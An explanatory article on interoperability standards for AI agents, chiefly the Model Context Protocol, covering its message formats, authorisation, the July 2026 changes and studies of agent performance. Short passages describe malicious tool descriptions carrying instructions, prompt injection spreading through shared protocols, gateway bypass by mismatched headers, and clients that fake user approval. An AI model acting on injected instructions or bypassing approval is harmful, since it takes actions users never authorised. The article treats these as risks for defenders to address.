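# How interoperability standards shape what AI agents can do and how they fail

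## What is an interoperability standard, and which ones do AI agents use?

An interoperability standard is a shared specification that lets products from different makers work together. With USB, for example, a keyboard from one company works with a laptop from another because both companies built to the same published document. Since late 2024, software companies have been writing such standards for AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks instead of only answering questions. The most widely used is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to calendars, databases and other software. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released it in November 2024. Standards get much less attention than new models do. They deserve more if much of what an agent can do, and of what goes wrong with it, comes from the connections around the model.

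### How an agent moves a meeting

Suppose someone asks a language model to move Thursday's budget meeting to Friday and tell everyone invited. The model cannot do this alone because it only takes in text and produces text.

A second program, the scaffolding, carries out actions for the model. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) calls it the harness. The scaffolding sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, which are functions for reading data or changing something outside the model. Here, one tool might search the calendar, another change an event and a third send email. The model replies with a short structured text that names the search tool and gives the search terms. The scaffolding runs the search and adds the result, say the event's time and six email addresses, to the text the model receives next. The model's next reply names the tool for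 changing events and gives the new time. The scaffolding makes the change, then sends the email when the model requests it in the same way. The loop ends when the model replies with an ordinary sentence telling the user that the meeting has moved. The agent is the model together with the program that runs it in a loop, letting it take actions and see the results.

The model's request has to become a message that a particular calendar service accepts. Google's and Microsoft's calendars use different field names and login procedures, so a programmer has to write a connector for each, which is a piece of code that translates between the agent and the service. A connector written for one agent often doesn't work with another, because makers of scaffolding have also had their own ways of describing tools.

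### The arithmetic of connectors

If ten agents must each work with 1,000 services, and each pair needs its own connector, programmers must write 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 connectors. If all the agents and services adopt one protocol, each needs only one piece of code that follows it, for a total of 10 + 1,000 = 1,010. In general, M agents and N services need M × N connectors without a shared protocol and M + N pieces of code with one. Adding an eleventh agent would take 1,000 new connectors without the protocol and one piece of code with it. The protocol saves work only when there are several agents, since a single agent would need 1,000 connectors without it and 1,001 pieces of code with it.

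Engineers call this the N×M integration problem, and *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents MCP as a response to it. The promoters of agent standards give the same reason for their work. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* says that every new data source needed its own custom implementation. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), engineers in finance and supply chains had to write new code for each pair of agents. In laboratories, where microscopes and robotic arms each come with their own software, Anthropic's *Model Hardware Standard research preview* says that connecting equipment usually takes weeks or months, but takes hours or minutes with its new device standard. These are sellers' accounts of their own products, and Anthropic's figure does not come from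 a controlled comparison, but they are consistent with the N×M arithmetic.

Ten thousand connectors is an upper limit, though, because nobody was going to write one for every pair. Most pairs would have stayed unconnected, so a protocol's main effect may be to expand what agents can reach, more than to lower anyone's costs.

A shared protocol also removes only part of the work. Xiong and colleagues point out that a tool's description can specify what the tool does and how to call it without settling whether a given call is authorised or safe in its context. In the meeting example, a standard format gets the change to the calendar but does not establish that this user may move this meeting.

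A translator can also reduce the number of adapters from M × N to M + N, without everyone agreeing on a standard. *LLM-Rosetta* (2026) describes one for the formats in which programs send requests to models. It converts each format into a common form, and from there into any other format. The companies that own the formats need not cooperate, but somebody has to keep the translator up to date.

### Protocols, standards and lock-in

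A protocol is a set of rules for the format and order of messages between programs. It becomes a standard when other makers build to it, though Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond (2026) acknowledge in *From TCP/IP to MCP* that the line between the two is blurred. ETSI's *Understanding ICT Standardization* (2025), a set of teaching slides from a European standards body, distinguishes de facto standards from formal ones. A de facto standard arises when enough of an industry chooses to use a specification. A formal standard comes from a recognised body with a set procedure, and such a body can later make a de facto standard formal by approving it.

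Standards of either kind benefit from a network effect, becoming more valuable to each user as more people use them. Each new MCP server (a program that offers tools through the protocol) gives agent makers another reason to support MCP, and each agent that supports MCP gives service owners another reason to write a server. Bucknall and colleagues cite a count of over 70,000 potential servers in February 2026, about fifteen months after MCP launched. The internet took about two decades to reach a similar number of connected computers.

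The same growth can produce lock-in, where switching is so difficult that users stay even when a better standard exists. People who promote shared standards usually present them as a cure for lock-in. "We want to avoid vendor lock-in for scientists," Jonah Cool of Anthropic said in Fortune's *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI with universal standard for scientists* (2026). A lab whose instruments all follow one open specification can replace its AI supplier more easily, but it then depends on the specification. Internet history has an example of this kind of dependence. In the 1980s, governments and large manufacturers backed OSI, a formally designed family of network protocols, against TCP/IP, the protocols that researchers were already using. By the early 1990s, Bucknall and colleagues recount, many of the committees designing OSI were coordinating their work by email over TCP/IP.

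### Three sources of standards

C. Bradford Biddle, a lawyer who studies technology standards, groups them by whether a formal standards body, an industry consortium or a single company produced them. In *How Many Standards in a Laptop?*, Biddle (2017) identified 251 interoperability standards in a laptop from about 2010, though slides on the study from an ITU (2010) conference put the real total at "probably closer to 500". Consortia had developed 44% of the 251, formal bodies 36% and single companies 20%.

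In *Linux Foundation is Eating the World*, Biddle defines a formal standards body as one with some direct or indirect authority from government. Ecma International meets that definition, and its standard for agents, the *Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP)* (2025), specifies messages between agents or between an agent and a person. China's market regulator has issued a series of national standards on agent interoperability, GB/Z 185—2026, which the appliance industry association CHEAA describes as the country's first at national level. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, has also begun work on the subject.

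Consortia are groups that companies form among themselves, without that authority. The main one for agents is the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others set up in December 2025 under the non-profit Linux Foundation. It had 247 member organisations by August 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026).

MCP began as a single-company standard, as did Anthropic's device standard of August 2026. A standard's category can change, however. Anthropic gave MCP to the AAIF thirteen months after releasing it, so it is now a consortium standard. Biddle says that technologies often reach formal bodies only after a consortium has gained market acceptance for them. If agent standards follow that path, the formal standards of 2025 and 2026 may matter less than what those bodies later adopt from industry.

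### The layers

Agents rely on several standards at once, each for a different connection. The table shows where each one applies in the meeting example, which now has two more details. One invitee works for a supplier that has its own scheduling agent, and the company runs an open-weight model, which is a model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

| Layer | What crosses it when the meeting moves | Main standard |
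|---|---|---|
| Agent to tool | The request to change the calendar event | Model Context Protocol (MCP) |
| Agent to agent | A request to the supplier's agent for a free hour on Friday | Agent2Agent (A2A) |
| Agent to user interface | Progress messages and an "approve" button on the user's screen | AG-UI, with MCP Apps as a rival |
| Program to model | The text that the scaffolding sends to the model, and the reply | No single one; many products copy OpenAI's Chat Completions format |
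| Model file to computer | The model's parameters, as the computer loads them | GGUF and safetensors |

The top two rows are the most settled. Google released A2A in April 2025, and the protocol joined MCP at the AAIF in August 2026. The two protocols do mostly separate jobs. *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) describes an imaginary restaurant whose agent orders ingredients in a hurry. The agent reads the stock list through MCP and deals with suppliers' agents through A2A, while two narrower protocols handle the checkout and the proof that someone authorised the payment. Unlike a tool, which has a described input and output, a supplier's agent can take time to respond, propose a substitute or ask for more information, and it need not reveal how it works.

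Standards for the user interface are still competing. AG-UI, from the company CopilotKit, carries a stream of events between an agent and an app. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, added support for it in March 2026, according to *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime now supports the AG-UI protocol* (2026). MCP Apps, an extension of MCP, lets a tool's maker supply a small web page that appears inside Claude or ChatGPT. *AG-UI protocol* (2026), from the consultancy Thoughtworks, recommended AG-UI for trial use in April 2026 but warned that agent interface designs were changing rapidly.

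The connection between program and model has no single standard. *LLM-Rosetta* identifies four formats, two from OpenAI and one each from Anthropic and Google, that cover the vast majority of commercial providers. OpenAI wrote one of them, Chat Completions, for its own service, and so many other products have cloned it that the programmer Simon Willison had hoped for a neutral standard based on it (Willison, 2026). Open Responses, a neutral specification, builds on OpenAI's newer format instead. Its listed supporters include OpenAI, Nvidia, Amazon's cloud arm and Hugging Face, but not Anthropic or Google. The formats can stay separate probably because translating among four of them is a small job, unlike translating among thousands of services.

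File formats, last in the table, get the least attention from people who write about agents. They determine which computers can run a downloaded model, and therefore who can run an agent without a company's permission.

### Are standards a hidden driver?

Zhou and colleagues argue that many of the largest gains in agents' reliability come from changes to the system around an unchanged model, such as better memory, reusable instructions, limits on what the agent may execute, and standard interfaces to tools. This is close to the claim that standards are a hidden driver of what agents can do, but it is weaker because it groups standard interfaces with several other improvements. It also does not separate the benefit of having a tool from the benefit of having it through a shared standard, although an agent can move a meeting just as well with a calendar tool behind a private connector.

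Splitting the claim into three parts makes it testable. Testing each part means comparing agents that use a shared standard with agents that have similar tools but no shared standard.

One part of the claim is that standards increase what an agent can do. They could put more tools within reach, and they could make each call more reliable, since the model fills in labelled fields instead of guessing at a format. An experiment would count against this if the same model, with access to the same services, did as well through private connectors or through the command line, where an agent types commands to run ordinary programs. Anthropic's own device standard lets agents work through MCP, the command line or code files, so MCP is not the only way to connect an agent to a device. Better models could also weaken this part of the claim. *SAGAI-MID* (2026) describes software in which a language model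 converts data between services whose formats do not match, and tests six models on ten such mismatches. Anthropic said at MCP's launch that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was good at writing MCP servers quickly. A model that can do that can also write private connectors, which makes needing 10,000 of them a much smaller obstacle.

The claim also implies that abilities that are easy to package as MCP servers should spread ahead of those that are not. Once somebody publishes an MCP server for making payments, every agent that supports MCP can gain the ability to pay, even if its maker never planned for it. If the claim is wrong, the mix of tools in use should follow what customers want and look much the same among agents with private connectors. It would also count against the claim if most published servers sat unused, because a large catalogue would then be weak evidence of what agents do.

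The last part is that standards change how failures spread, which leaves open whether they make matters better or worse on balance. When thousands of products share a specification and the code that implements it, a single flaw or repair can reach all of them. A shared way of passing text from tools to models might also widen the reach of prompt injection, in which a model wrongly treats text in the data it reads as an instruction. Zhou and colleagues expect some improvement, because a protocol can make permissions and records of actions explicit enough for other software to check. This part would be wrong if incident records showed that failures stayed inside single products, or came from the models' own errors, and that they happened about as often and spread about as far with private connectors as with shared standards.

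## How does an agent use a tool through the Model Context Protocol?

MCP defines the messages that pass between an agent's scaffolding and the programs that offer it tools. The language model never handles these messages, so when it outputs a request to move Thursday's budget meeting, the scaffolding has to put the request into MCP's format.

The client is the part of the scaffolding that exchanges messages with a server. Each client communicates with one server, as the Agentic AI Foundation explains, so an app that uses a calendar server and an email server runs two clients. According to the Model Context Protocol specification's overview, the design borrows from the Language Server Protocol, which did a similar job for code editors and programming languages.

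### Finding a server

Before a client can send anything, it needs either a program to start or a web address to contact. A user or an administrator usually enters this in the app's settings or picks a server from a directory. Claude's directory listed over 950 servers in July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

The MCP project also runs a public registry that lists servers but does not host their code. Each entry gives a server's name, description and version, and either the package to download or the address of a remote server. It can also list settings the user must supply, such as a key for the calendar service. The registry checks that a publisher controls the account or web domain in the server's name, so a stranger cannot publish under a bank's domain. It does not check that the server does what its description says. Other directories can copy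 the entries and add their own reviews.

### Asking for the tools

The client's first important message is `tools/list`, which requests a description of every tool on the server. For a calendar server with one tool, a simplified request and reply look like this:

```json
{ "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "tools/list" }
```

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
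    "tools": [{
      "name": "move_event",
      "description": "Move a calendar event to a new time",
      "inputSchema": {
        "type": "object",
        "properties": {
          "event_id": { "type": "string" },
          "new_start": { "type": "string" }
        },
        "required": ["event_id", "new_start"]
      }
    }],
    "ttlMs": 300000,
    "cacheScope": "private"
  }
}
```

The fields have these meanings:

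- `jsonrpc` gives the version of JSON-RPC, a general format for requests between programs that MCP uses for all its messages.
- `id` is a label chosen by the client. The reply repeats it, so the client can match replies to requests.
- `method` names the operation.
- `resultType` shows whether the reply is final or the server needs more information first.
- `name` identifies the tool. Two servers may both offer a tool called `search`, in which case the client has to tell them apart, for example by adding a prefix.
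- `description` explains in ordinary language what the tool does.
- `inputSchema` lists the arguments that the tool accepts. Here there are two, both text and both compulsory.
- `ttlMs` is the time in milliseconds for which the client can treat the list as fresh, in this case five minutes.
- `cacheScope` states whether computers that serve many users may store a copy.

A real request also has a `_meta` field, which gives the protocol version and the optional features that the client supports.

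Two users of the same server can receive different lists of tools. The Model Context Protocol specification's *Tools* (2026) allows the list to depend on the permissions that come with the request. For example, a user who only has permission to read a calendar might not see `move_event`.

The client then adds the tools' names, descriptions and input schemas to the model's prompt, in whatever format the model's provider uses. MCP has no rules for this step. Because the descriptions are part of the prompt, a vague one can lead the model to the wrong tool, and a malicious one can contain its own instructions.

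### Making the call

Suppose the model has already found the meeting with a search tool and now picks `move_event`. The client sends the second important message, `tools/call`, and the server makes the change and replies:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "move_event",
    "arguments": {
      "event_id": "evt_58",
      "new_start": "2026-12-11T10:00"
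    }
  }
}
```

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [{
      "type": "text",
      "text": "Budget meeting moved to Friday at 10:00."
    }],
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

In the request, `params` holds the tool's `name` and the `arguments` that the model has filled in to match the input schema. In the reply, `content` holds the result, which is a sentence here but can also include images, sound or links to files. The client adds this content to the model's next input.

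If the model asks for a date in the past, the server sets `isError` to true and explains the problem in `content`. The client should show this explanation to the model so that the model can correct the date. If the tool does not exist or the message is malformed, the server returns a numbered error instead. The client may also pass that error on, but the model is less likely to be able to fix the problem.

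Sometimes the server needs an answer from the user before it can finish. If the meeting room is taken on Friday, the server can set `resultType` to `input_required` and include a question. The client asks the user, then resends the original call with the answer attached. In the Model Context Protocol project's July 2026 release announcement, the head of product at Supabase, a database company, says it wants to use this to have users confirm the cost of a new project or a query that would delete data.

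### Local and remote servers

A local server runs on the same computer as the agent. The client starts it as a separate program, writes each message as a line of text to the program's standard input and reads the replies from its standard output. Standard input and output are the text channels that command-line programs use. This setup suits tools that work with files on the user's computer.

The client reaches a remote server over HTTP, the protocol that web browsers use. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) rules, each message is a separate request to a single web address. The server can send the result at once or, for a slow job, send progress reports first. Messages mean the same thing whether the server is local or remote, so a tool's maker can move the tool from a laptop to a data centre without redefining it.

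Remote requests also repeat the method and the tool's name in the HTTP headers, the labels sent with a web request. A company can use these to block every call to `move_event` at its network gateway without reading the message. The server must reject a request if its headers and contents don't match. Otherwise, a client could get a forbidden call past the gateway by naming an allowed tool in the headers.

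### How authorisation works

A remote calendar server has to know whose calendar it may change. MCP leaves authorisation optional, but remote servers that use it should follow OAuth, a system that lets one app act on a user's account in another without learning the password. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) rules set out the process, which in outline runs as follows:

1. The client sends a request with no credentials. The server refuses it and points to an authorisation server, the service that can grant access.
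2. The client opens that service's page in the user's browser. The user logs in and approves certain permissions, such as changing calendar events.
3. The authorisation server returns a code, which the client exchanges for an access token, a string of characters that acts as a temporary key.
4. The client attaches the access token to every later request, and the calendar server checks it each time.

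A server must accept only access tokens issued for its own use, so a token for the calendar server does not give access to the email account. If the agent attempts something its permissions don't cover, the server can refuse and name the missing permission, and the client can then ask the user for it. Permissions usually cover kinds of action, so a token that lets an agent move the budget meeting will generally let it move every other event in the calendar too.

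Local servers skip this process and take their credentials from the computer they run on, for instance from a key the user has saved in its settings.

### What changed in July 2026

Each version of MCP is named after its release date. The current version, 2026-07-28, is the fifth, and it changed how every request works.

Under the previous version, from November 2025, a client opened a connection by exchanging introductory messages with the server. A remote server then issued a session number, which the client attached to each later request. This was awkward for large services, which spread their traffic over many machines. Only the machine that issued the number had a record of the session, so operators had to send each client back to the same machine or keep a shared store of sessions. The July version removed the introductory messages and the sessions (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*,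 2026). Each request now contains everything needed to process it, so any machine can answer it.

Some tasks still need continuity between calls, such as filling a shopping basket, where the agent has to add each item to the same basket. The server now returns an identifier for the basket, which the model includes in its later calls. The Model Context Protocol team argued in May 2026 that this works better than a hidden session because the model can reason about the identifier and pass it from one tool to another. Jones (2026), in *MCP Is Growing Up*, also likes the change but warns that it gives tool developers more responsibility. An identifier that gives its holder unlimited power only moves the risk to another layer. The specification advises servers that use authorisation to check, on every call, that the caller may use the identifier. The model must still carry the identifier forward,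 so if it confuses two of its user's baskets, it can put an item in the wrong one, and the permission check will not catch the mistake.

If the connection breaks before the result arrives, the client can no longer resume the old reply and must send the request again with a new `id`. An email server that had already sent the message could then send it again, unless its developer has added a way to recognise repeated requests.

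The other changes concern how MCP adds and retires features. Extensions, which are optional additions to the protocol, now have a formal process, with their own maintainers and version numbers. A client and a server use an extension only if both support it. One extension is MCP Apps. Another, Tasks, is for long jobs. The server returns an identifier, which the client uses to check on the job's progress. Keeping these features optional keeps the core protocol small, but two products that both support MCP may be unable to use some features together.

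The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification already required authorisation servers to use OAuth 2.1, and new rules make authorisation stricter. When a client uses many servers, each with its own authorisation server, an attacker who controls one authorisation server may be able to trick the client into sending it a code that came from another. To address this, clients must now check the sender's identity whenever the response includes it, and must not reuse their credentials with a different authorisation server. But the rules only advise authorisation servers to include their identity. If one leaves it out and has never advertised support for it, the client goes ahead without the check. The specification states that a later version is expected to make including it compulsory.

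The Model Context Protocol's *Feature Lifecycle and Deprecation Policy* gives developers time to adapt by normally requiring a feature to be marked as deprecated for at least twelve months before the maintainers can remove it. The minimum is ninety days if the feature poses an active security risk that nobody can fix in place. Sampling, which let a server request text from the client's model, is now deprecated. Its replacement has servers contact a model provider directly, which Jones notes can make them harder to move between providers. The maintainers can remove Sampling on 28 July 2027 at the earliest, so it should survive the next version, which the Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap schedules for 30 March 2027. The policy did not protect sessions, because the release that adopted it also removed them. Products can still support both designs if the client falls back to the old introductions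 when it connects to an older server.

Developers who work from blog posts can get the details wrong. The May post on the release candidate uses `inputRequired` as the marker for a pending question, but the final version uses `input_required`, and a client must treat a value it does not recognise as invalid. The sample request in the July announcement omits the protocol version and the client's capabilities from `_meta`. Both fields are required, so a server that follows the final specification would reject the request.

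### What the protocol enforces and what it leaves to the app

A protocol can enforce a rule when the program at the other end can detect a violation, but the specification contains many rules that no other program can check.

| Subject | Rule | If a product ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Version and capabilities in each request | Compulsory | The server rejects the request |
| A valid access token | Compulsory where the server requires authorisation | The server refuses access |
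| The server's checks on its inputs | Compulsory | The client cannot tell |
| Accurate hints about a tool, such as "read-only" | Clients must distrust them unless they trust the server | The hint looks the same, true or false |
| The user's approval of a call | Recommended | The call goes through |

The last row matters most for safety. The rules on tools say that there "SHOULD" always be a person who can refuse a call, which the specification treats as a recommendation. It marks requirements with "MUST". The Model Context Protocol overview uses the stronger word when it states that apps "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but it writes it in lower case, and it gives such words their special force only in capitals. The same page states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level".

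A `tools/call` request has no field that proves a person approved it, so the calendar server receives the same message whether or not the user clicked "approve". A server can ask the user a question through `input_required`, which helps when the client relays the user's actual answer. But a badly built client could fill in "accept" without asking the user.

Clients and servers can name themselves in each message, but the Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) warns that nobody verifies these names and that they should play no part in security decisions. The project scores its official code libraries on a shared set of tests, and a new rule now needs a matching test before it becomes final. This makes the libraries more consistent, but a company can still use a library that passes every test to build an app that never asks its users for approval.

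### Why tool descriptions cost tokens

Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words and are unrelated to access tokens. Providers generally charge by the token, and each model has a limit on how many it can process at once. A model keeps no memory between requests, so the scaffolding normally has to send the tool descriptions with each request.

Suppose an agent is connected to ten servers with 20 tools each, and each tool's definition (its name, description and schema) takes up 150 tokens. The definitions then add 200 × 150 = 30,000 tokens to each request to the model. Moving the meeting takes four requests, one each for the search, the change, the email and the final reply to the user. That makes 120,000 tokens of definitions for a job that uses three tools. Each added server increases this total, even if the agent never uses it, and gives the model more tools to choose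 from.

Caching reduces part of the cost, because many providers charge less for the opening part of a prompt if it is identical to one they have recently processed. This is why the July version advises servers to list their tools in the same order each time, since a reordered list would count as new text. Cached descriptions still take up space in the model's input. The `ttlMs` field saves the client from fetching the list from the server again, but the model still has to read the list.

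With tool search, the scaffolding leaves out most of the descriptions and gives the model a single tool for searching the catalogue. In the example, the model searches for "calendar and email", and the scaffolding adds the descriptions of the three matching tools. The first request contains one description and the next four contain four each, a total of 17 × 150 = 2,550 tokens instead of 120,000, plus a little for the search itself. Tool search adds a step, and a search can miss the right tool, in which case that tool's description may never reach the model.

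With code execution, the model writes a short program that calls the tools, and the scaffolding runs it in a restricted environment. The model can look up tool descriptions as it needs them, which shortens its input. Processing the results in the program often shortens the input even more. If someone asks an agent to find the free hours in 50 colleagues' calendars, ordinary tool calls would put all 50 calendars into the model's input, while a program can compare them and return only the free hours. But a program can also make dozens of calls in a second, too fast for a person to approve one at a time, so the app has to get approval for the whole program or set limits on what it may do.

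Both methods work with existing MCP servers because they change only the scaffolding. Two agents connected to the same servers can therefore have very different costs and may also choose tools differently.

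## Does a shared tool protocol make agents more capable?

An experiment that finds agents doing better or worse "with MCP" may have tested any of three changes. Suppose an agent can use a calendar only by clicking on the screen. Giving it a tool for moving events adds an ability, or at least a much shorter route to one. If the agent could already move events by typing a command, an MCP tool for the same action changes only how the option is presented to the model. If the researcher takes away the screen and the command line and leaves one MCP server, the agent can do only what that server's tools allow, which might include moving a meeting but not booking a room for it.

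Adding a tool or limiting an agent to a catalogue changes the agent's access, meaning what it can reach. Offering the same action in another format changes its presentation. *The Devil Is in the Interface* (2026), a study of coding agents, points out that people who propose new tools often change both at once, which makes it hard to tell what caused the result.

Five experiments from 2025 and 2026 are relevant to MCP, and their results seem to conflict. In one, tools more than doubled a model's success rate. In another, agents with MCP tools succeeded about half as often as agents without them. Much of the conflict arises because the experiments changed different variables.

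### Adding tools to an agent that uses the screen

In *OSWorld-MCP*, Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025) gave 158 tools to agents that otherwise operate a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. The agents had 361 tasks in ordinary programs, such as copying a spreadsheet column to a new sheet. At each step, an agent with tools could call one or keep clicking and typing. Each model attempted the tasks with and without the tools, under a limit of 15 or 50 steps, and the results are averages of three runs.

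With access to tools through the shared protocol, OpenAI's o3 completed 20.4% of tasks at 15 steps, up from 8.3% without them. Claude 4 Sonnet, which was much better at using the screen, improved only from 40.1% to 43.3% at 50 steps. o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two weakest models at screen control, gained the most. But Qwen2.5-VL, another weak model, gained less than a percentage point at 50 steps and took longer over its tasks.

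Part of o3's gain could come from saving steps, since installing a code editor extension takes one step with a tool and at least four by clicking. But o3 completed fewer tasks with 50 steps and no tools (12.8%) than with 15 steps and tools.

A filter showed the agents only the tools for the program in use, rather than all 158. When the researchers removed the filter, Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate at 15 steps fell from 20.5% to 15.5%. That was still about twice its 7.4% rate without tools, but showing the full list had removed more than a third of the benefit.

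The tools also suited the test unusually well. Jia and colleagues had o3 write code to solve the benchmark's own tasks and turned the 72 working solutions into candidate tools. They took another 192 candidates from existing MCP servers. Reviewers then removed duplicates and any tool that fitted only one task. A company connecting an agent to servers that other people wrote would probably see smaller gains.

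The experiment keeps the model, the tasks and the step limit fixed, and changes what the agent can access. It is good evidence that tools help, but it does not test the same tools through a private connector, so it cannot show that providing them through MCP makes them help more.

### Four ways to use an online shop

Steiner, Peeters and Bizer (2025), in *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*, built four imitation online shops and gave agents 91 jobs, such as finding the cheapest white Xbox with at least 512 GB of storage, or buying a particular product. Four models did the jobs through four interfaces:

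- **HTML:** the agent clicks through the shops' ordinary web pages.
- **Retrieval (RAG):** the agent searches a single index of all four shops' pages, and calls ordinary Python functions to buy things.
- **MCP:** each shop has its own server, with its own tools, field names and format for answers.
- **NLWeb:** each shop's MCP server accepts questions in plain language, and all four shops answer in the same vocabulary, schema.org.

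| Interface | F1 | Jobs completed exactly | Tokens per job | Cost per job | Time per job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTML | 0.67 | 57% | 241,000 | $0.52 | 291 s |
| Retrieval | 0.77 | 68% | 47,000 | $0.10 | 50 s |
| MCP | 0.75 | 62% | 140,000 | $0.27 | 62 s |
| NLWeb | 0.76 | 64% | 71,000 | $0.10 | 53 s |

F1 runs from 0 to 1. It combines the share of returned products that were correct with the share of correct products that the agent returned.

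All three alternatives outperformed the web pages, but they also used a search that matches products by meaning, while the HTML agent used the shops' own free-text search. Some of the rise in F1 may come from the better search. The time saved is easier to attribute to the interface, because the HTML agent needed 23 steps on average to fill in forms and move between pages.

The retrieval agent had the highest F1 without using MCP, so a shared protocol was not necessary for good results here. But the agent used an index of four competing shops, which someone would have to build and keep current. MCP did better on purchases, with an F1 of 0.92 against 0.86, but only because GPT-5 mini did badly with the retrieval agent's functions.

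The comparison between MCP and NLWeb is closer to a test of standardisation. NLWeb runs over MCP, and the search behind it works in the same way. With NLWeb, accuracy hardly changed but token use fell by half. MCP fixes the format of a call but lets each shop name its own fields, so adding a standard for the content of the answers may save the model some work. However, NLWeb introduces both a shared vocabulary and plain-language questions, and the experiment can't separate their effects. The saving also varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4's token use fell from about 232,000 to 46,000 and GPT-5's from 120,000 to 57,000, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini saved 6% or less.

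### When the catalogue is the only way in

*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026), from the software company ServiceNow, reports the result that looks worst for MCP. It tests agents on 729 tasks across three business platforms: ServiceNow's own, GitLab for software development, and ERPNext for managing a company's orders and records. It uses the same four models throughout (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and varies how the agent connects to the platform.

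One agent had only the tools of an existing open-source MCP server, another had a web browser, and a third had a command-line terminal and file storage. The third agent used the terminal to write its own requests to the platform's API, the set of requests that the platform accepts from other programs. Each range in the table runs from the lowest-scoring model to the highest.

| What the agent had | Success on all 729 tasks | Success on the 444 tasks possible for all three | Cost per task, all tasks |
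|---|---|---|---|
| MCP tools | 33–39% | 52–60% | $0.11–0.58 |
| Browser | 69–80% | 70–79% | $0.43–3.97 |
| Terminal | 73–79% | 73–79% | $0.09–1.22 |

Bechard and colleagues blame the result in the top row on the tool catalogues, which consisted mostly of narrow tools for single operations, rather than on the protocol. Their set-up supports this explanation, because the browser agent also worked through an MCP server. That server's 21 tools let the agent click, type and read pages, so it could do almost anything a person could do in a browser.

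One task was to order an iPad. The agent with the ServiceNow tools found the iPad in the company's catalogue but had no tool for placing an order, so it created a support ticket instead and failed the task. On that platform, 210 of the 330 tasks needed something the server didn't offer.

Removing the impossible tasks narrowed the gap but did not close it. Even when a tool existed, it often exposed only some of the API's options. A tool for reporting an incident might have a handful of fields when the API accepts dozens, and an agent that needs one of the missing fields can't complete the task.

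The researchers then gave the two Claude models no terminal or files, only a single tool that could send any request to the platform's API. Sonnet completed 73.5% of all tasks and Opus 79.2%, slightly more than the same models did with a terminal, at about a quarter and a fifth of the cost, respectively. So most of the terminal's advantage came from unrestricted access to the API. A developer could offer such a tool through MCP today, but would lose the tighter permissions that separate tools allow.

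The number of tools on a server was a poor predictor of success. Agents completed 12–19% of tasks on ServiceNow's server, which had 83 tools, and 45–49% on GitLab's, which had 81. They completed 56–69% on ERPNext's, which had only seven tools, though those seven could create, read or update any kind of record.

Other interfaces have gaps too. Ten ServiceNow tasks required an administrator to act as another user, which depends on data stored in the browser. The terminal agents failed all of them, while the browser agents completed 95%.

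This study shows what a company can expect if it installs these servers as they are and lets the agent use nothing else. The researchers did not extend the servers, and they acknowledge that more complete servers could do better. Most of the tasks took only a few API requests on a single platform, so the results may not apply to long jobs across several systems.

### The same actions in two formats

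In *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, Shi, Pang and Li (2026) changed only how a model's possible actions were presented. The model saw the same list of actions either as MCP tools with named fields or as commands with text options. In both cases, its choices went through the same checks and had the same effects, and the task, information and budget were the same.

Six models were tested in three text simulations: household chores (ALFWorld), shopping (WebShop) and simple science experiments (ScienceWorld). Qwen3-14B scored 20.1 with MCP tools and 56.7 with commands on the chores, but 64.4 with MCP tools and 59.5 with commands on the shopping tasks.

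MCP scored higher in eight of the 18 combinations of model and simulation, and commands scored higher in ten. Commands averaged 1.6 points higher overall, but without Qwen3-14B's result on the chores, MCP averaged 0.5 points higher. Changing the format can therefore greatly affect one model's score on one task, but neither format has a general advantage.

The experiment also bears on the idea that labelled fields make each call more reliable. In the shop, all six models had fewer failed attempts with MCP, by 1.1 to 8.9 percentage points. Two of the six still got a lower final score, which is possible because a correctly written call can still go to the wrong product page.

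Some of the harm from an awkward format can be repaired. Shi and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash choose an action first and then write it in the required format. If the format was wrong, the software asked the model to correct it without changing the action. Scores rose by 0.8 to 9.0 points in all three simulations with both formats. A company could make this change in its scaffolding without waiting for a standard to be revised.

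Shi and colleagues also report that 94.3% of 2,004 paired runs took a different course under the two formats. The format may not have caused all of these differences, since two runs with the same format can also diverge if the model's output varies. The commands were also specific to the simulations, so the experiment doesn't test one of the main arguments for the command line, which is that familiar programs appear often in a model's training data.

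### Seven scaffoldings and one job

In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026) set out to measure the overhead of using MCP. They gave every agent the same task on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code: find a reported issue, make a specified change in a separate copy of the code, propose the change to the project, and count the files in a folder. The researchers checked the results on GitHub rather than relying on the agents' own reports.

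The study used seven scaffoldings and five models, though not in every combination. Five scaffoldings could work with either GitHub's MCP server, which has 44 tools, or its command-line program. The other two, pi and Tau, did not support MCP.

In 13 cases, the same model in the same scaffolding finished the job both with MCP and with the command line. The ratio of MCP tokens to command-line tokens ranged from 0.43 to 29, with a median of 0.93. Both extremes are real differences, but most of the other ratios could be chance. Nine of the 13 fall between 0.61 and 1.30, and when the researchers repeated identical set-ups, the largest token count was typically 1.5 times the smallest.

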